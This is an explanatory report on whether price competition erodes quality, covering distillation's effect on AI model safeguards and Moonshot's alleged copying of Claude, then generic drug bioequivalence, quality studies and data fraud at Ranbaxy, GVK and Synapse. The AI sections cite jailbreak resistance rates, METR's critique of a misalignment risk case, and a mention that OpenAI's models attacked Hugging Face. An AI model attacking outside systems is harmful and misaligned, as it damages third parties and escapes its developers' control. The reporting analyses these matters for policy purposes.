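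| Model | Before training | Distillation in chat format | Distillation in plain text | Same data in chat format, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma | 11.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation did more harm than training without a teacher for Llama and Gemma, but slightly less for Qwen. Training on plain text, which leaves out the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, reduced the damage. But the plain-text models also improved less at following instructions, so a developer that cares mainly about ability has a reason to keep the markers, even though that format is less safe.

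*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), which ran 46 tests on more than 120 models, found a much larger drop with another method. A robustness score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after a kind of distillation in which the student model learns only from the teacher's answers and never gets corrections on its own answers. The score mostly measures whether small changes in wording confuse a model on language exercises, such as judging whether a review is positive, so it is weak evidence about whether the model would help a criminal.

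A safe teacher model does not guarantee a safe student model. *Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which either a harm-avoiding or a harm-accepting teacher scored the answers used to train two students, with three runs for each. The students trained with the harm-avoiding teacher were more careful in all six comparisons. But most of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher making its students less careful, and the harm-avoiding teacher gave no consistent advantage over an unaltered one.

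Even deliberately copying refusals can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found this in student models trained on the safe refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, and the paper suggests that distillation may amplify such small weaknesses. By contrast, *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% safety gain when a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 learned from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The distilled model's reasoning got worse, though, which a company competing on ability may not accept.

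Commercial models give another reason to doubt that distillation must destroy safeguards. Anthropic has accused both MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports jailbreak tests by Holistic AI, which sells tools for managing AI risk. MiniMax M2 and Claude 4.5 both resisted 100% of the jailbreaks, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42%. Two Alibaba models scored 84% and 32%, and the company's wealth, nationality and open weights cannot explain that difference. F5 Labs rated MiniMax M2 well below Anthropic's best, so the 100% score probably overstates its resistance. Still, MiniMax's result is hard to explain if copying always removes safeguards.

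Distillation most likely weakens safeguards unless the developer checks for the damage and repairs it. Followers that compete on ability and price have less reason to check, but they have the resources to do so.

### The accusations against Moonshot

The American government made its most specific accusation of copying in July 2026. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to develop Kimi K3, and of building an internal platform for distilling American models.

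Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Xia's joke that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also objected, pointing to a lack of evidence, and that some praised K3's technical innovations.

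Xia's timeline is a good argument against Moonshot having built all of K3 from Fable's outputs. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that Moonshot used them late in training, which can be quick. DeepSeek needed about 41,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, which 512 chips could finish in just over three days. The dates are also less clear than Xia suggests, since the Future of Life Institute puts Fable's first public release in June, days before the US government ordered its suspension. Moonshot could also have distilled older Claude models, as Anthropic had already alleged it did. The public evidence doesn't show whether Moonshot used outputs from Fable or older Claude models to train K3.

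The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 does well on general tests but poorly at advanced hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for help with such hacking, so a company copying Claude would collect few examples of it. The British and American institutes tested the American models with such filters turned off, so they measured skills that a copier could hardly access.

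Distillation is a plausible explanation, but Chinese models may simply be worse at hacking in general. They have trailed American models at it since at least early 2025, long before Fable existed, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did even worse than K3. Tests in other subjects that Anthropic blocks, such as advanced biology, would help distinguish the two explanations, because K3 should also be unusually weak there if distillation is the reason.

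If The Decoder is right, Anthropic's filters unexpectedly protected the public by keeping some dangerous skills out of K3, a rival's model. But the filters did not train K3 to refuse requests, because a blocked request produces no useful answer to copy, and a company collecting training data has a reason to discard refusals.

### Are the leaders a sound yardstick?

The index reviewers graded the leaders 1.68 points below an A on average and the followers 3.36 points below, so the leaders' shortfall is half the followers'.

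The leaders have also lowered their standards by weakening their pledges to pause near a danger threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind would support one. But these proposals would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. No company has promised to go first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

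Safety pledges that depend on competitors' actions fit the theory that racing erodes safety. But the leaders' closest competitors are one another, so followers may have had little to do with the change.

METR, an independent evaluator, found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's safety case. In October 2026 it reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. It considered Anthropic's risk report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

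METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had written a detailed report and let outsiders examine it. A follower that publishes no such report avoids this kind of criticism without being any safer. The leaders' shortcomings are therefore a reason to ask more of every developer rather than to excuse followers that do less.

The same shortcoming is also more dangerous in a stronger model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A leader with a safety grade of C may pose more danger today than a follower with an F whose models are half a year behind. But once the follower's models become that strong, anyone may be able to download them.

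## Did price competition lower the quality of generic drugs?

Price competition has probably lowered the quality of some generic drugs, mainly old and cheap ones, but the average generic seems to work about as well as the brand it copies. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009) reports that generics made up 69% of American prescriptions in 2008 but only 16% of prescription spending. Their share of prescriptions has since passed 90%.

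### How a generic drug wins approval

A new medicine must go through long, expensive clinical trials before it can be sold. In the United States, the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets generic makers skip most of them. Instead, the maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product has the same active ingredient, dosage form (such as a tablet) and route into the body as the brand-name drug. It must also show that the two are bioequivalent, meaning that about the same amount of the drug reaches the blood at about the same speed.

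To test this, researchers usually give volunteers the brand on one occasion and the generic on another, and take blood samples after each dose. They then calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the brand's for two measures, the peak concentration of the drug and the total exposure, which is the area under a graph of concentration over time. The FDA requires the 90% confidence interval for each ratio to lie between 80% and 125%, as *Quality of Reporting of Bioequivalence Trials Comparing Generic to Brand Name Drugs* explains. These limits are reciprocals, so if a generic delivers 80% as much drug as the brand, the brand delivers 125% as much as the generic.

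A confidence interval is the range of values for the true ratio that are consistent with the trial's results. It is narrower when the trial is larger or the volunteers' results vary less. The whole interval must lie within the limits, so a generic can fail even if its measured ratio is well inside them. In these hypothetical trials, the interval runs from the measured ratio divided by a margin of error to the measured ratio multiplied by that margin.

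| Measured ratio | Margin of error | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.09 | 87% to 104% | Passes |
| 85% | 1.09 | 78% to 93% | Fails |
| 95% | 1.25 | 76% to 119% | Fails |

With a margin of 1.09, a generic passes only if its measured ratio is between about 87% and 115%. A generic whose true ratio is 80% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Approved generics usually come much closer to the brand than the rule requires. Davit and colleagues reviewed 2,070 studies from 12 years of FDA data. CFPCLearn, a Canadian training site for family doctors, reports that the average difference was 4.35% for peak concentration and 3.56% for total exposure, and that total exposure differed by less than 10% in 98% of the studies. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations* found similar averages in another 120 studies, although in the most extreme case the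 generic's peak concentration was 118.5% of the brand's.

These figures cover only generics that were approved, and they come from the manufacturers, some of whom falsified their data. Two generics can also differ from each other more than either differs from the brand. If one delivers 92% of the brand's exposure and another delivers 108%, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 17% more exposure to the drug. This matters most for drugs whose effective dose is close to a harmful one.

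### What approval leaves out

Bioequivalence trials test a drug's design and the batch that the company made for the trial, but production may continue for decades. George Ball, an Indiana University researcher who used to manage medical product factories, points out in his *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025) that two companies can make the same design in completely different ways. One may use well-trained staff and premium ingredients, while the other uses poorly trained staff, badly calibrated equipment and dubious suppliers.

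Good manufacturing practice rules limit this freedom but leave a lot to managers' discretion. For example, they require a company to train its employees but don't specify how rigorously, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry* (Roddel, 2018). The FDA inspects factories but otherwise relies mostly on the makers' own tests. It tests only a few dozen marketed products a year, according to a paper by Suarez and colleagues that Clark-Joseph submitted to the same Senate committee in *Poisoned Pills* (2026).

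Once several companies have approval to sell a generic drug, hospitals see what looks like the same product at several prices, so a maker that spends more on maintenance or better ingredients can't charge more for it. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, and the economist Marta Wosińska made this argument in a 2013 paper on shortages of injectable drugs, blaming "the inability of the market to observe and reward quality" (summarised in GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*). *Federal policies to address persistent generic drug shortages* (Wosińska and Frank, 2023) adds that when supplies fail, much of the burden falls on patients instead of hospitals.

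Galdin (2024), in *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages*, estimated how private American buyers choose suppliers of injectable drugs. The buyers were very sensitive to price, but a supplier's history of shortages had a small and statistically insignificant effect on their choices. Reliability is easier to observe than purity, so buyers who give little weight to reliability are unlikely to pay more for purity.

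Economic theory does not settle whether competition leads drug makers to cut quality. If a regulator fixes the price, competition improves quality, since companies have little else to compete on. If companies set their own prices, some models predict that competition lowers quality and others predict the opposite, according to Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*.

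### Matching drugs by where they were made

The FDA treats the place where a drug is made as confidential, which long made it hard for researchers to compare factories. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) linked each drug to its factory using a public database of drug labels that includes factory identifiers. They used the drug's approval number to link it to reports in the FDA's adverse event database.

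They then matched drugs that had the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration. The sample contained 2,443 drugs, 1,284 from emerging economies and 1,159 from advanced ones, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. India made 93% of the drugs from emerging economies, and the United States made most of those from advanced economies. The researchers counted only unexpected events with serious outcomes, such as hospitalisation, disability or death.

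Indian-made generics had 54% more of these events than their American-made equivalents, after the researchers adjusted for sales volume and other factors. Mature generics, which had been on the market for several years, accounted for the whole difference. John Gray, one of the researchers, said in a release from the Kelley School of Business that older drugs keep getting cheaper and the pressure to hold down costs grows. The pattern also makes sense if approval checks a drug's design well and quality slips later.

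The adverse-event reports are the weakest part of the study. The person filing a report may be wrong about the cause, and most events never reach the database. If doctors and companies reported 10% of serious events for American-made drugs and 15.4% for Indian-made ones, the 54% gap would appear even if the drugs were equally good. Ball, who worked on the study, told the Senate that random errors in the data would have made such a strong effect hard to find. That is true, but reporting habits may also differ systematically between companies. However, a habit that affected all Indian-made drugs should also have produced a gap among newer ones.

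The 54% is a ratio, so it does not show how likely any patient is to suffer harm. It also does not show which part of production went wrong. ScienceAlert reports that the researchers want the FDA, which has much more detailed data, to find out.

### The Indian companies' reply

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 leading companies, rejected the study. According to Deccan Herald, the alliance argued that adverse-event reports cannot prove causation, are subject to reporting biases and don't show how many people took each drug. The first two objections are fair. The third is weaker because Noh and colleagues adjusted for the volume of each drug sold.

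The alliance also pointed out that, besides the FDA, regulators from the European Union, Britain, Australia, Brazil and Canada inspect Indian factories. The share of Indian companies' FDA inspections that ended in the worst rating fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, when the worldwide figure was 14%. This is a good reason not to assume that a typical Indian factory is bad. But the FDA usually announces inspections in advance in India and not in the United States, so the ratings may make Indian factories look better than they are.

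The alliance added that low costs need not come from poor quality, because Indian companies have large automated plants, cheaper labour and their own supplies of active ingredients. FDA's *Securing the U.S. Drug Supply Chain* (2019) supports part of this. It cites a World Bank estimate that China and India had a cost advantage of about 40% over the United States and Europe in 2004, and lists cheaper labour, energy and transport among the savings available in developing countries. It also mentions weaker environmental rules.

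Finally, the alliance denied that manufacturing locations are secret, since the law requires the manufacturer's address on every pack. The alliance is partly right, because Noh and colleagues found the locations in labelling data. But finding them took a large research project, and Galdin notes that even hospitals and wholesalers cannot always tell which factory made a drug.

### Is the problem price or place?

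Noh and colleagues compared manufacturing locations and inferred the role of price from the age of the drugs. Gray, Aleda Roth and Michael Leiblein had earlier found that moving production abroad can lower quality for reasons other than price. They matched 30 factories in Puerto Rico with mainland American factories owned by the same companies and making the same or similar drugs. Four experts, including one with 34 years at the FDA, devised a score for inspection results from 1994 to 2007.

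Medical Xpress' *Quality problems more likely in offshore drug plants, study finds* (2011) reports that the Puerto Rican factories had a higher quality risk. Gray said the practical difference for patients was small. The gap was unrelated to distance from headquarters, local education or the number of similar factories nearby, so differences in language and values were the most likely explanation. Such differences make it harder for headquarters to pass on know-how that isn't in manuals. The researchers could not rule out a cause specific to Puerto Rico.

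Price competition probably doesn't explain the gap between the U.S. and Puerto Rico plants. Each pair of factories had the same owner, and Fierce Pharma's *Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants* describes the 16 companies as big multinationals running established plants. If language and distance from good practice can lower quality within one rich company, they could also explain part of the gap for Indian plants. Most low-cost followers in AI are Chinese, so it is similarly hard to separate the effect of price competition from the effect of location.

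Ball, Shah and Wowak used the FDA's list of approved drugs to measure how much competition each product faced, and compared this with 939 recalls by 64 companies between 2002 and 2014. More competition was associated with more recalls for serious defects that could kill patients or cause them reversible harm, but fewer recalls for minor problems such as small labelling errors.

Managers have little choice about recalling a dangerous drug, but they can often decide whether a minor fault deserves a recall. The researchers therefore suspect that competition leads companies both to make more mistakes and to overlook small ones. Popularity alone doesn't easily explain why minor recalls fell. Popular drugs attract more makers and give more people a chance to notice defects, which should increase minor recalls as well as serious ones. This is the best evidence that price competition matters apart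 from location, though it is still a correlation.

Galdin's newer work links offshoring to shortages of injectable drugs between 2002 and 2019. All three estimates show an increase, but its size depends heavily on the method. Drugs whose production had moved to Asia were 56% more likely to run short than American-made ones, and their shortages lasted 130 days longer on average. When Galdin followed similar drugs before and after some of them moved abroad, the increase was only 13%. A third method, meant to account for companies choosing which drugs to move, gave an increase of 54% for drugs whose production moved entirely to Asia.

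Shortages are an imperfect measure of quality, because a storm or a trade dispute can also cause one. Still, the FDA attributes more than 60% of generic shortages to quality concerns, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Schulman and Kellermann that Clark-Joseph also submitted. Galdin argues that companies move abroad partly to escape strict oversight, which lets them cut costs by accepting a higher risk of disruption. On this account, price pressure encourages companies to cut corners where oversight is weak.

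### Evidence that generics work as well as brands

Clinical studies generally find that generics work as well as brand-name drugs. *Clinical Equivalence of Generic and Brand-Name Drugs Used in Cardiovascular Disease* (Kesselheim, Misono and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 47 studies, 38 of them randomised trials. Across the trials with suitable data, which had 837 participants, the combined difference between generics and brands was practically zero (−0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.08). All five trials of warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe range, found the versions equivalent. Yet 23 of 43 editorials on the subject took a negative view of substituting generics.

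The trials had weaknesses. Their quality scores averaged 2.4 out of 5, according to GaBI Online's *Brand name drugs are not more effective than generic versions*. A later review, *Generic versus brand-name drugs used in cardiovascular diseases*, also found generic and brand-name drugs equivalent, but noted that many trials used healthy volunteers and that very few both measured serious outcomes and followed patients for more than three months.

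*Comparative effectiveness of generic and brand-name medication use* (Desai, Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2019) studied real patients on a much larger scale. To account for the nocebo effect, in which people do worse because they expect a treatment to be worse, the study used authorised generics, which are brand-name pills sold as generics. Patients who take them think they are getting an ordinary generic, so any difference between them and patients who take ordinary generics is less likely to come from expectations.

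The study compared ordinary generics with authorised versions of eight drugs in 2.26 million matched pairs of patients, using outcomes such as heart attacks, fractures and psychiatric hospitalisation. Twelve of the 16 comparisons showed similar results, three favoured ordinary generics and one favoured the authorised versions.

Patients who started on generic versions of two antidepressants had 5% and 7% more psychiatric hospitalisations than those who started on the brands. But patients on authorised generics, whose pills were identical to the brands, also had more, by about 6% and 11%. The differences therefore probably came from the patients or their expectations.

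The most alarming estimate of harm comes from Suarez and colleagues, who put the cost of the worst 10% of generics at $18.4 billion in 2024. For epilepsy, they multiplied an extra cost of $3,254 per patient on generics by about 260,000 people, a tenth of those taking generic epilepsy drugs, to get $845 million. The calculation assumes that the drugs caused the extra cost. Desai and colleagues weaken that assumption with their finding that patients' outcomes can differ even when the pills are the same. Several of the paper's authors also work for or with Valisure, a laboratory that sells drug testing.

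*Can Generic Medications Be a Safe and Effective Alternative to Brand-Name Drugs* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent review, covered 87 studies of heart drugs. It found no clear overall difference in the risk of a major cardiac event, which was 1.02 times as high for patients on generics as for those on brand-name drugs (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15). Statins, which lower cholesterol, were an exception, with a 13% higher risk for patients on generics. Drug companies funded 41 of the 87 studies, but funding source made no significant difference to the results for cardiac events.

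Clinical studies also miss rare or slow harms. In 2018, companies began recalling valsartan, a blood pressure drug, because some batches contained impurities that can cause cancer. The FDA estimated one extra cancer for every 8,000 people who took the highest contaminated dose for four years. If all 837 people in the pooled trials had taken that dose for four years, we would expect about 0.1 extra cancers. A trial could have shown that valsartan controlled blood pressure and still missed the cancer risk.

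### A lower average or a wider spread?

Tests of the pills themselves suggest that quality problems are concentrated in certain products. For a project with the US military, Valisure bought 228 versions of 13 essential medicines from wholesalers and tested them for contaminants, dose and how fast they dissolve. An expert panel rated each version green (no concerns), yellow (some concerns) or red (major concerns). The table gives some of the results that Schulman and Kellermann published.

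| Medicine | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium sulfate | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Vancomycin (an antibiotic) | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Metformin (for diabetes) | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Atorvastatin (a statin) | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Tacrolimus (prevents organ rejection) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All 13 medicines | 166 | 27 | 35 |

Nearly three quarters of the products were rated green and 15% were rated red. Valisure profits when people worry about drug quality, but other laboratories confirmed the red results. A red rating does not prove that a product harms patients or breaks the law, since the project was not designed to measure either. The tests also cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether differences in quality between products grew as prices fell.

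Studies of average outcomes could easily miss a minority of bad products. Suppose 15% of generics raise patients' risk of a heart attack by 20% and the rest match the brand. If all the generics sell equally well, the average risk rises by only 3%, well within the range that Luo and colleagues could not rule out. Desai and colleagues also limited their direct comparison with brands to the two years before and after generics arrived. Noh and colleagues found no gap among young generics, so their result does not contradict that of Desai and colleagues.

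Valisure found no relationship between price and quality for potassium chloride, and cites studies of three other kinds of drug that found the same. If makers cut quality only because their prices were too low, the cheapest versions of a drug should be the worst. *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers* compared generics in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria that came from countries without the strictest regulators. Prices were similar whichever country the drugs came from, but 28.9% of Nigerian-made samples were substandard, compared with 15.3% of Chinese-made ones.

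These results count against the simple idea that cheap drugs are bad drugs. They fit the argument of Woodcock and Wosinska much better, because buyers who can't see quality will pay a good maker and a bad one the same. Good quality may not even cost much more. After the recalls of valsartan and related drugs, their prices rose by 7%, compared with 13% for a similar class of drugs that had no such recalls, according to a 2022 paper by Teasdale, Light and Schulman. (Light runs Valisure.)

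Price competition removes the reward for quality from every maker, but only some respond by cutting quality. Others keep their standards up, perhaps because they fear inspectors, sell in several countries or have better managers. The most likely result is that quality varies more between makers and falls slightly on average, by too little for clinical studies to detect. There is strong evidence that some products are worse, but the evidence that price made them worse is weaker, because it rests on the age of the drugs in one study and the pattern of recalls in another. A better test would follow the same factories over many years and measure whether their drugs got worse as prices fell.

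## How did generic drug makers get away with false data?

Generic drug makers got away with false data because regulators judged their drugs mostly by records from the makers or from laboratories the makers paid. Even after someone reported a problem, regulators took years to act, and most of the drugs stayed on sale in the meantime. The table compares four cases.

| Company | Who supplied the data or samples | Who checked them | What gave the problem away | How long it took |
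|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolar (US) | Bolar | A contract laboratory, then the FDA | A letter the FDA found while investigating bribery | 7 years from the laboratory's first doubts to the discovery of its letter |
| Ranbaxy (India) | Ranbaxy and a contractor | The FDA, the World Health Organization (WHO) and other regulators | A WHO inspection and a whistleblower | Almost 9 years from the internal investigation to the guilty plea |
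| GVK Biosciences (India) | Staff at GVK's clinic | Regulators in several countries | An insider's email and two inspections | 7 years from the first known false heart traces to the suspensions |
| Synapse Labs (India) | Synapse | Drug companies and several regulators | Blood results that matched too closely | About 11 years from the first suspect studies to the suspensions |

### Bribes and switched capsules

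After the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, generic makers competed to win FDA approval quickly. FDA Commissioner Frank Young told a House subcommittee in 1989 that many of them put "tremendous pressure" on reviewers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DRUG BUREAU CHIEF DEFENDS FDA ON PAYOFFS* (1989). Some companies paid for faster reviews. Three chemists in the FDA's generics division pleaded guilty to accepting illegal gifts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Ban on Generic Drugs From 2 Firms*. Par Pharmaceutical and its subsidiary Quad pleaded guilty to offering bribes.

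Other companies cheated on the tests. Vitarine wanted to sell a copy of Dyazide, SmithKline's blood pressure drug, so it put Dyazide itself into Vitarine capsules and submitted them as its own product. *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Vitarine's chief executive admitted the fraud. Congressman John Dingell, who led the House investigation, complained that the FDA had approved the copy after a study in which SmithKline's product "was compared to itself". A drug tested against itself is almost certain to pass. Vitarine made millions of dollars before the FDA found out.

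In 1982 Pharmakinetics, an outside laboratory Bolar had hired to test a generic drug, wrote to Bolar questioning whether the sample was really Bolar's product. Bolar then sent tablets that looked legitimate, Pharmakinetics continued the testing, and the FDA approved the drug. The FDA found the letter only during the bribery investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*.

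In July 1989 an FDA investigator asked Par for the material it had used in a bioavailability test, and a Par employee handed over a sample from current production instead, according to Citeline's *PAR's GENERIC VERSION OF MAXZIDE RECALLED JULY 24 DUE TO SAMPLE SWITCH*. Dingell suspected that the material used in the test was a rival's drug disguised as Par's.

In Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress, Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), a former official in the FDA's generics office recalls other tricks. Some companies had secret manufacturing rooms behind false walls. Others made up the data on how long their drugs would last, and the official remembers wondering how companies always managed to fax such data within hours of a request.

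Congressional investigators uncovered the corruption before the FDA did. When the FDA examined 12 generic makers, it found only two free of problems, and the Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems* notes that both had minimal production and sales. The United States had about 350 generic companies, so these results do not show that most of them cheated. But several dozen firms made the vast majority of generics, and the guilty companies included some well-known ones.

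### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and the first foreign generics company to sell in the United States. Its troubles began with Vimta, a laboratory it had hired to test its AIDS drugs. According to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), Ranbaxy's managers read in a 2004 WHO inspection report that many of the patients in Vimta's study did not seem to exist and that results from different patients were identical. Vimta maintains that it ran the studies properly and did not know Ranbaxy would submit them to the WHO.

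Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, asked the engineer Dinesh Thakur to find out how extensive the problem was. Eban (2013) reconstructed the investigation in *Dirty medicine* from interviews and more than 1,000 confidential company documents. Thakur's team compared Ranbaxy's raw manufacturing data with what the company had told regulators in each region. Within ten days, the team had enough for a preliminary report. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. For some countries it had invented all the data, and for others it had used its best results from elsewhere. Company scientists also told the team that Ranbaxy had substituted brand-name drugs for its own in bioequivalence tests, much as Vitarine had done.

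In late 2004 Kumar told a committee of the board that Ranbaxy had fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. Kumar wanted to withdraw the affected drugs, repeat the tests and tell regulators. The directors did not back the plan, and Kumar resigned within two days. Thakur left the following April.

Ranbaxy later admitted in court to some of the fraud, including false stability tests. These tests show how long a drug lasts. A company stores samples under controlled conditions and tests them at intervals, such as three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy gave false dates for its tests, ran some of them on the same day instead of months apart, and kept samples in a refrigerator, where drugs usually decay more slowly. Consultants had warned the company about problems in 2003 and 2005, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*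 (2013).

### Why Ranbaxy kept selling

Thakur wrote to the FDA in August 2005. The agency found the allegations credible and planned an urgent inspection, but it gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. Thakur heard from former colleagues that senior managers had stationed themselves at the plants and were producing documents for the inspectors. The FDA had passed the Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004. In February 2006 its inspectors knew where to look, and found that staff routinely threw away raw data and that the stability chambers were full of samples with no record of what they were.

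The FDA then stopped considering new drugs from Paonta Sahib, but Ranbaxy could still sell the drugs it already had on the market and apply for approvals from other plants. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy products, 11 of which it had approved after Thakur first contacted the agency.

Generic drug makers got away with false data partly because the burden of proof was on the FDA. An FDA official told Thakur that only proof of fraud could reverse an approval, and another worried about losing the case on a technicality. The agency did not require Ranbaxy to prove that its data from Paonta Sahib were genuine until February 2009. The FDA also judged each factory separately. Ranbaxy had applied to make generic Lipitor, a very popular cholesterol drug, in India, but it switched the planned manufacturing site to an American plant that was not under investigation. The FDA approved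 the generic in November 2011.

Demand for cheap medicine added to the pressure on the FDA. In 2006 an FDA official told Thakur that the agency was "under a lot of pressure to approve" Ranbaxy's version of another cholesterol drug by the day its rival's exclusive rights ended. The FDA's own mistakes also helped Ranbaxy. Robins Kaplan's *Ranbaxy Labs v. Burwell* describes applications that the agency tentatively approved, partly because of fraudulent reporting and partly because of its own error, and later rejected. The FDA maintains that it acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

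Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors charged no executives. Ranbaxy's generic Lipitor alone brought in $600 million in its first six months, though that figure is sales rather than profit. A penalty also deters less when it is delayed. At an interest rate of 10% a year, $500 million payable in nine years is worth about $212 million today.

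### GVK Biosciences

Drug companies hired GVK to run bioequivalence studies at its clinic in Hyderabad and used the results to win approval for their medicines. In May 2012 a former employee anonymously emailed regulators in several countries, accusing GVK of replacing the blood results of 14 people in a trial of felodipine, a blood pressure drug, because the real results would have made the trial fail. Regulators inspected the clinic that summer, and the French agency found the allegation highly credible, according to The Wire's *There's No Romance in this Story of Fudged Clinical Trials*, which Thakur wrote after obtaining the inspection reports. But the trial was for the American market, so the French could do little except warn other regulators to check GVK's data carefully.

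French inspectors returned in May 2014 and found false electrocardiograms (ECGs) in all nine trials they inspected. ECGs record the heart's electrical activity and help doctors monitor volunteers' health. At least ten people had falsified the recordings between July 2008 and 2013, according to the official letter quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA opens investigation into India’s GVK Bio over ECG falsifications* (2014). FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap* explains that GVK had submitted one person's results for several volunteers.

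The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed about 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested. About 300 had enough evidence from other studies. The agency recommended suspending the other 700 (EMA, *GVK Biosciences*), and the European Commission made the recommendation binding in July 2015. The figure of 700 counts each strength of a tablet separately, so it covers far fewer different drugs.

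GVK BIO called the decision disproportionate. In its response, the company quoted the French agency's statement that the ECGs were not essential to showing bioequivalence. It also submitted opinions from cardiologists who thought the ECGs could have come from different people. The EMA found no evidence that any of the drugs had harmed patients or failed to work.

GVK was right that a false ECG does not prove that the blood results are false. Hurtmanns (2015), in *European Union Article 31 referral procedures*, points out that regulators rejected the studies because of the ECGs, not the bioequivalence data. But at least ten employees invented records for five years, so it is hard to know which of the clinic's other records to believe. The felodipine allegation concerned blood results, which makes the EMA's caution easier to defend.

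### Synapse Labs

The evidence against Synapse came from volunteers' drug levels, not ECGs. Spanish inspectors examined its laboratory in Pune remotely in November 2020 and again in 2022. In more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018, they found several pairs of volunteers whose drug levels rose and fell almost identically, according to EMA's *Assessment report* (2024). People absorb and break down drugs at different speeds, so these patterns should differ. With 780 possible pairs in a 40-volunteer trial, one close match might be a coincidence, but repeated matches across more than 20 studies suggest that someone copied the data.

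Companies that had used Synapse replied that the volunteers were of the same race and related to each other. The EMA answered that even relatives would not have exactly the same blood levels over time. The companies also pointed out that several European regulators and the FDA had inspected Synapse and found it compliant, and that the companies' own monitors had seen nothing wrong. When they re-analysed the data, in some cases with software designed to find copied curves, they found problems in only two studies. The EMA was not reassured, because earlier inspections could easily have missed this kind of fraud.

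The review covered more than 400 medicines, and the European Commission ordered most of them suspended in May 2024. The FDA also rejected Synapse's studies that June. The EMA again found no evidence of harm, but it noted that routine safety monitoring may not detect a generic that delivers slightly too much or too little of a drug.

### Why the checks failed

The approval system relied on trust. Gary Buehler, who led the FDA's generics office for ten years, said that it "requires the ethical behavior of the applicant". A reviewer could see whether the numbers met the legal limits but not whether they came from real tests. Regulators of AI face a similar problem when developers test their own models.

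Using outside laboratories did not solve this problem. After the 1989 scandal, the FDA required generic makers to hire independent companies for bioequivalence tests, but the makers still chose and paid them. A laboratory that fails too many of its customers' drugs may lose those customers. Pharmakinetics took its doubts to Bolar, which was paying for the test. GVK and Synapse both produced suspect data while testing other companies' drugs.

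Inspections were too rare and too predictable. In 2009 American regulators inspected 40% of domestic drug plants but only 11% of foreign ones, according to a government audit that Eban cites. At those rates, a domestic plant could expect a visit every two and a half years and a foreign plant every nine. Foreign plants got weeks of notice, and their inspections often lasted less than a week, while domestic inspections could last six weeks.

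Even frequent inspections could miss fraud. Semler, a laboratory in Bangalore, says the FDA had inspected one of its facilities six times before a surprise visit found a spreadsheet with fabricated data. Semler blames a rogue employee, according to RAPS's *A Rogue CRO Employee, a Suspect Spreadsheet*.

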